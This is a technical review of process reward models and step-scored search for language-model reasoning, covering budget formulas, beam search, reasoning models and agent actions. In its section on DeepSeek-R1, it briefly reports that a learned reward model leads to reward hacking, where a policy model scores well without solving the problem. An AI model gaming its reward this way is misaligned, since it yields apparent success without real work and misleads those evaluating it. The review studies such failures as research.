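The 10th percentile is a cautious estimate. Training penalizes overestimates of the success rate nine times as heavily as underestimates, so the true rate should exceed the prediction about 90% of the time. Using the middle estimates, the average error for Qwen2.5-7B fell to 9 points on MATH-500 and 10 on AIME. But low errors on AIME can make a PRM look more accurate than it is. Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of those problems per attempt, so a PRM that always predicted zero for it would look almost perfect.

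The corrected estimate then sets the budget. If each solution succeeds with probability $p$, the number needed for a chance $C$ of at least one success is

$$N = \frac{\log(1 - C)}{\log(1 - p)}$$

rounded up. For a 99% chance, this gives 2 solutions if $p$ is 0.9, 7 if it is 0.5 and 44 if it is 0.1. An optimistic PRM is dangerous here. If it reports 0.9 when the truth is 0.1, the system stops after two solutions and has a 19% chance of including a right one.

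Park and colleagues applied the formula to best-of-N on MATH-500 with a maximum of 64 solutions.

| Policy model | Best-of-64 | Budget from original scores | Budget from corrected scores | Average solutions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 46.7% | 62.2% | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.6% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 15 |

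The original scores were so optimistic that the system drew about one solution per problem. With corrected scores, it lost 1 to 2 points and cut generation by between a third and three-quarters. On AIME, however, it used more than 90% of the full budget. The formula assigns the most solutions to the hardest problems, even those the policy model has almost no chance of solving. Park and colleagues suggest that a system could decline to answer those problems or pass them to a stronger model.

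For beam search, the method varies the beam width. With eight continuations per path, the search keeps the fewest top candidates that together provide enough attempts. If the two best have cautious estimates of 0.30 and 0.26, the formula requires 16 attempts at the lower estimate, which two paths provide. If every estimate is 0.05, the search keeps all eight. On MATH-500, with the same four policy models, this used 53–90% of the full budget and lost 1.4 to 2.2 points of accuracy. Varying the number of continuations instead saved less but kept accuracy within about a point of the full search. These results come from single runs, and the search selected candidates only at every fifth step.

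None of this fixes errors in the ranking. The best-of-N test still used the original PRM to choose the answer. A correction that lowers all scores without changing their order does not change which candidates beam search keeps, but it does change the odds in a softmax and so affects particle filtering.

### Retraining the scorer on its mistakes

To repair the ranking, the PRM has to learn from its own errors, which *adversarial training* deliberately provokes. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator rewrites a correct step to make it wrong, and the PRM classifies the result. The generator is rewarded when the PRM accepts the wrong step, and the PRM is rewarded when it judges the step correctly. As the PRM improves, the generator has to produce subtler errors to earn a reward, so the PRM keeps getting harder examples.

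Both rewards depend on knowing whether the rewritten step is wrong. A generator can easily rewrite a step into a different but valid one, and if the training data labels that as an error, the PRM learns to reject good steps. The game also doesn't address empty steps. A step such as "Establish formula" contains no false statement, so a PRM can become excellent at this game and still score such steps above calculations.

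The alternative is to train on the text the search finds, which is where the scores need to be accurate. Joo and Klabjan point to ReST-MCTS*, which alternates PRM-guided search with updates to the policy and value models, and to PRIME, which updates the rewards using the outcomes of completed solutions. These methods require repeated training runs, and some also require known answers. One round is unlikely to be enough, because the repaired PRM leads the search to different text. The PRM that Shihab and Afrin repaired still had exploits.

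### What caution costs when the scores are good

Every rule that relies less on the scores protects viable paths from bad scores but wastes effort when the scores are right. Suppose a pool of 16 candidates contains only one that is viable. In one case, the PRM scores it 0.90 and each of the others 0.40. In the other, the PRM is badly wrong and scores it 0.50 and each of the others 0.90. The table gives the chance that the viable candidate survives one selection.

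| Rule | Good scores | Bad scores |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Draw 4, τ = 0.1 | over 99% | 0.5% |
| Draw 4, τ = 1 | 34% | 16% |
| Draw 16, τ = 1 | 81% | 50% |

Drawing four candidates at a temperature of 1 beats ranking only if the PRM gets more than about 80% of such selections badly wrong. Drawing 16, as a particle filter does, beats ranking once the PRM gets more than about 27% of them badly wrong. When the scores are good, however, the particle filter concentrates less on the viable path, giving it fewer than two of the next 16 steps on average, compared with four for beam search.

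The experiments show the same trade-off. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, random selection added at most 2 points on GSM8K, where the verifier made fewer mistakes, and more than 11 on problems unlike the verifier's training data. In Joo and Klabjan's test, raising the fixed error limit from 0.1 to 1 lowered accuracy from 78% to 74%.

The right amount of caution therefore depends on how often the PRM is wrong about the policy model's own steps, which a small pilot can measure. The pilot records the candidates and scores from a few hundred selections, then generates several completions of each candidate to show which are viable. Every selection rule can then be tested on the same recorded candidates without generating anything new. The comparison should count how many viable candidates each rule keeps as well as whether it keeps any, since a rule that almost ignores the scores can do well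 on the second measure alone. The best two or three rules then need to be tested in a full search, because the recorded candidates can't show how an early choice changes later ones.

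## Deciding whether to use step scores with models trained to reason at length

Some language models can correct their own mistakes, which weakens the case for using a PRM to filter them out. Before the final response, these *reasoning models* write a long thinking trace in which they try approaches, check results and go back when something looks wrong. DeepSeek reports that its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote 8,793 thinking tokens per problem on a set of 2024 competition problems, while GPT-4o, which isn't trained to reason at length, wrote 711 tokens. A long trace is already a kind of search, though it follows one path at a time and has no separate scorer.

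Suppose a solution has ten stages and the model gets each one right half the time. Independent sampling needs 1,024 attempts on average to get all ten right. A model that notices every mistake immediately and redoes that stage writes only about 20 stages, the length of two solutions. An accurate PRM gives step-level search much the same advantage, so a PRM and the model's own self-correction are partly substitutes. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) proves that reflection can reduce the number of attempts from exponential to polynomial, but that it gives no such improvement, and can do harm, if the model locates its errors only late.

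### A solution that repairs its own mistake

Blank lines are a poor way to divide a thinking trace because they break up connected thoughts and produce a very large number of steps, as Yang, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the First Error*. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their policy model on about 2,000 solutions that a language model had divided by meaning. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) started a new step at the word "Alternatively", which often marks a change of approach, and not at "Wait", which occurs too often to be useful. In their benchmark, the first step under this rule averages 1,355 tokens, many times the length of an ordinary step.

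Even with clear steps, the labels can be wrong for the purpose. Suppose a reasoning model solves the flamingo problem like this, with invented chances of success:

| Step | First-error label | Label that allows repair | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Friday: 18 pink | Correct | Correct | 90% |
| 2. Saturday: 6 turn white, so 18 pink and 6 white | Wrong | Wrong | 70% |
| 3. Sunday: 36 pink and 6 white, a difference of 30 | Wrong | Wrong | 65% |
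| 4. "That makes 42, but the neighbours brought only 36. The white ones used to be pink." | Wrong | Correct | 95% |
| 5. So 30 pink and 6 white, a difference of 24 | Wrong | Correct | 99% |

The first-error labels follow *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which treats a partial solution as wrong once it contains an error, whatever steps follow. The next column uses two rules from Yang and colleagues. *Error propagation* marks a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and *error cessation* marks a step as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach.

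A PRM that had learned the first-error labels would reject this solution even after it reached the right answer. One that had learned to allow repairs would accept the finished solution, but it would still give step 2 a low score, and the search may drop the path before the model has written step 4. Only a score that estimates the chance of success would show at step 2 that the path is worth keeping, though a candidate that correctly counts 12 pink flamingos should still rank higher. Scoring less often also helps, because a block that covers steps 2 to 4 gets its score after the repair.

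Reasoning models also make Monte Carlo labels less reliable as a measure of correctness. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) suggests that a model that is good at repairing reasoning produces poor labels for judging it. Xie and colleagues use a language model to find continuations that explicitly correct the step, and count them as failures. This suits a correctness score, but it discards information that a search needs about whether the policy model can recover.

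### How often reasoning models recover

Liao and colleagues gave two small reasoning models a first step in which the reasoning was sound but the result had been changed by 1 or 10. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on R1's output, and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B. This is a severe test, because a wrong number at the end of otherwise good reasoning is hard to notice without redoing the work.

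More natural mistakes reduced accuracy less. Liao and colleagues also paired 53 competition problems with faulty openings written by the 7-billion-parameter model. Most of the open models they tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower than when starting afresh, a difference of about two to six problems. Qwen3-235B-A22B, which had the highest accuracy, scored no lower. The benchmark contains only openings from which two smaller models had failed to recover, so it probably understates how often models recover. The Qwen3 result suggests that a more capable policy model has less need for a PRM to remove its bad steps, though one model is little evidence for a trend.

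### Why DeepSeek abandoned PRMs and tree search

In the paper on R1, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, list PRMs and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) among their unsuccessful attempts. They give three reasons for dropping PRMs:

1. It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labeling doesn't scale.
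3. A learned PRM leads to reward hacking, where the policy model finds ways to score well without solving the problem. Retraining the PRM takes more compute and complicates the training process.

The DeepSeek-R1 paper considers PRMs useful for reranking finished solutions and assisting a guided search. It concludes that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning is small compared with the extra computation. It is therefore a mistake to cite R1 as evidence that step scores don't work at test time.

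DeepSeek's researchers tried using MCTS to produce training data. The policy model marked its reasoning steps with tags, and a value model guided the search for answers. The researchers then trained both models on the results before the next round. A text can be continued in far more ways than a chess game, so they limited the number of extensions from each point, which could trap the search in a poor region. The search also needed a value model that was accurate at every step, which was difficult to train. The researchers accept that MCTS can help at test time with a value model trained in advance, but they couldn't use search to make the policy model improve round after round.

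Other researchers have continued to work on both methods. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds tree search into reinforcement learning. To choose which partial solution to extend, it searches the whole tree instead of always working down from the root. *PRISM-MCTS* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) combines a PRM with a memory that lets branches share useful ideas and known mistakes.

### PRMs built for long reasoning

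Yang and colleagues first measured how badly older PRMs judge solutions in which the model makes a mistake, fixes it and reaches the correct answer. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM recognised 88% of these solutions as correct, compared with 98% of error-free solutions. The figures were 59% and 93% for Skywork's PRM, and 27% and 79% for Math-Shepherd's.

They then trained their own PRM on 1.7 million samples labeled by a reasoning model using the two rules. In best-of-64 on MATH-500 it reached 81.6%, against 77.8% for the next best PRM. In a greedy search with eight candidates per step, its lead was only one point, 75.0% against 74.0%, and on AIME 2024 it solved five of 30 problems instead of four. We would expect this smaller lead from the flamingo example, since labels that allow repair help most once the solution contains the repair. The policy model was also much weaker than R1.

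In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) used PRMs to pick 1,000 thinking traces for fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model. The model scored 67.8% on MATH-500 when trained on traces picked by Math-Shepherd, no better than with a random selection (68.4%). It scored 77.0% with traces picked by Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM, and 84.8% with traces picked by their own 7-billion-parameter PRM. Their PRM learns to score each step from GPT-4o's judgement of it, its coherence with the previous step, and its similarity to the final response.

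Zou and colleagues also used the PRM in reinforcement learning, which bears on DeepSeek's objection. Adding its scores to the usual reward for correct answers raised a 7-billion-parameter R1 model from 50.2% to 54.6% on AIME 2024. This shows a benefit at small scale, but doesn't show that the PRM would hold up in a training run like DeepSeek's. They also report gains in best-of-N, but didn't test step-level search.

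Some newer scorers are by design better suited to finished traces. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) scores a whole thinking trace at once. *GPRM* (2026) scores each step using the steps both before and after it. To use the later steps, a search would have to generate them first, which brings back the extra computation of lookahead.

### Search with long blocks

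The best evidence for guided search with reasoning models comes from Wang and colleagues, whose search scores blocks of 4,096 tokens instead of steps. To train their value model, they cut traces at random points, had a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model complete them, and used the completions' outcomes as labels. The table gives average accuracy across four competitions with 30 problems each.

| Policy model | Budget | Majority vote | Vote weighted by value | Value-guided search |
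|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 256 | 39.7% | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 128 | 50.5% | | 56.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64 | 59.6% | | 61.0% |

With the smallest model, the search gained 6.0 points over majority voting, but 3.5 of those points came from weighting the votes. When Wang and colleagues chose blocks at random and kept the weighted vote, accuracy fell, so the scores did help guide the search. With older PRMs, either Qwen's or Math-Shepherd's, searching added only 0.4 points to the weighted vote.

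Part of the gain may come from more solutions finishing within the length limit. Up to half of the small model's ordinary solutions hit that limit, and the value model learned to count unfinished solutions as failures. Solutions from the search were 12% shorter on average. Raising the limit might give some of the same gain without a search.

With the 14-billion-parameter model, the lead shrank to 1.4 points, or less than two problems out of 120. On AIME 2025, the search with this model did worse than the vote (59.6% against 67.0%). Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger model's traces differ too much from the value model's training data. The budget was also smaller, so model size may not be the only cause.

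Of the block sizes tested, from 16 to 16,384 tokens, 4,096 worked best. Solutions averaged about 11,000 tokens, so a typical one had about three scored blocks. Scoring this infrequently, rather than after every paragraph, gives the model room to correct itself before the next selection.

Liao and colleagues go further by selecting only once. They generate the first 512 tokens of 64 solutions, score these openings with Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, finish the best 16 and take a majority vote. Scoring only the openings also keeps the input short enough for the many open PRMs that accept only about 4,000 tokens. Across four policy models and four sets of problems, average accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of a majority vote over all 64 completed solutions, while using less than 30% of the tokens.

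The PRM may contribute little to the saving. The same number of tokens is enough to finish about 18 unselected solutions, and a vote among those might do nearly as well. Replacing the PRM with one ten times the size, or with an ORM, also made little difference. A pilot of the method should therefore include the vote of 18 for comparison.

### Scoring an agent's actions

An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task by using tools, such as running code or opening web pages. Each action ends a step, so the steps are easier to delimit than in a thinking trace, but it is harder to tell a fatal error from a useful one. For example, when a database query fails because it uses the wrong column name, the agent learns the column names from the failure and can then fix the query.

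*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) tested PRMs on steps from data-analysis agents that contained errors but still led to correct answers. Existing PRMs often scored these steps as fatal, which would make a search drop paths that would have reached correct answers. PRMs that only read the code also can't check whether its output makes sense. The paper's remedy, DataPRM, interacts with the environment to check results.

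Other researchers have built scorers and tests for agents more generally. *AgentPRM* (2025) rates steps by promise and progress, which closely resemble the value and progress scores used in mathematics. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) tests PRMs on tool use, because a search over actions depends on accurate step scores. Zheng and colleagues' survey also describes Web-Shepherd, which filters the paths of agents that navigate websites.

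A separate scorer has drawbacks for agents too. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, notes that a separate scorer adds computation and must be well calibrated. It instead derives step-level training signals from the policy model itself.

Searching over actions also requires a way to undo them. If the agent works in a copy of a database, a search can run four queries and keep the best. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, the PRM would have to score each candidate before the agent acts, without access to the result.

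### From small open models to the models of late 2026

In January 2025, R1 solved 97.3% of MATH-500 in a single attempt, leaving about 13 problems that search could help it solve. By late 2026, the strongest models solve nearly all problems like these, as well as those from AIME, so these benchmarks can no longer show whether search helps a leading model.

Some lessons from small models should still apply, because they don't depend on the policy model. Every selection can discard a good path, near-identical paths share their mistakes, and a PRM has to be accurate on the text that the search produces. But the best beam width, the budget at which search falls behind and the size of the gain vary even among small models, so those values are a poor guide for a far stronger one.

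A strong model may again need search on problems it seldom solves, at the limit of its ability. But a 7-billion-parameter PRM probably can't judge reasoning that a leading model finds hard, so the scorer limits the search. A value model can learn from outcomes without checking the reasoning, but it needs many solutions to problems with known answers. Wang and colleagues used over 30 billion tokens of traces to train one for a small model.

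No leading laboratory appears to have said publicly whether its current models use step-scored search. DeepSeek's account covers only the development of R1, and the research at Tencent doesn't show what the company deploys.

### When step-guided search is worth its cost

Longer reasoning is the better use of compute when the model often runs out of tokens before finishing or can find its own mistakes early. On the 2024 competition problems, GPT-4o solved 24.7% in one attempt, and a vote among 16 attempts barely improved on that. R1 solved 61.8% in one attempt, using fewer tokens than GPT-4o's 16 attempts combined. The two models differ in more than their training to reason, but the gap is large enough to count as evidence for longer reasoning.

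For a model that reasons at length, sampling independent attempts is usually the next thing to try. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that independent attempts beat successive attempts in one context, mainly because successive attempts explore less. On AIME 2024, R1 averaged 79.8% for one attempt and 86.7% for a majority vote of 64. At least one of the 64 attempts was right on 90.0% of the problems, so always picking a correct answer when there was one would have solved only one more problem than the vote. Independent sampling is also simpler when a program can check every finished solution.

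Step-guided search makes most sense when the policy model often writes good partial solutions but rarely completes one, and seldom recovers from its mistakes. A pilot can measure recovery by having the model continue from partial solutions with known errors. The scorer should estimate the chance of success, and should be trained, or at least tested, on the same model's traces. With reasoning models, it is safer to start with a few selections between long blocks than with one at every paragraph. For agents, step-guided search is more useful when a failed action has serious consequences and the search can copy or restore the environment.

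The search should then beat a vote over finished solutions that is weighted by the same scorer and uses the same total compute. If it doesn't, the scorer is more useful after the solutions are finished, when it can no longer discard one that the model was about to correct.
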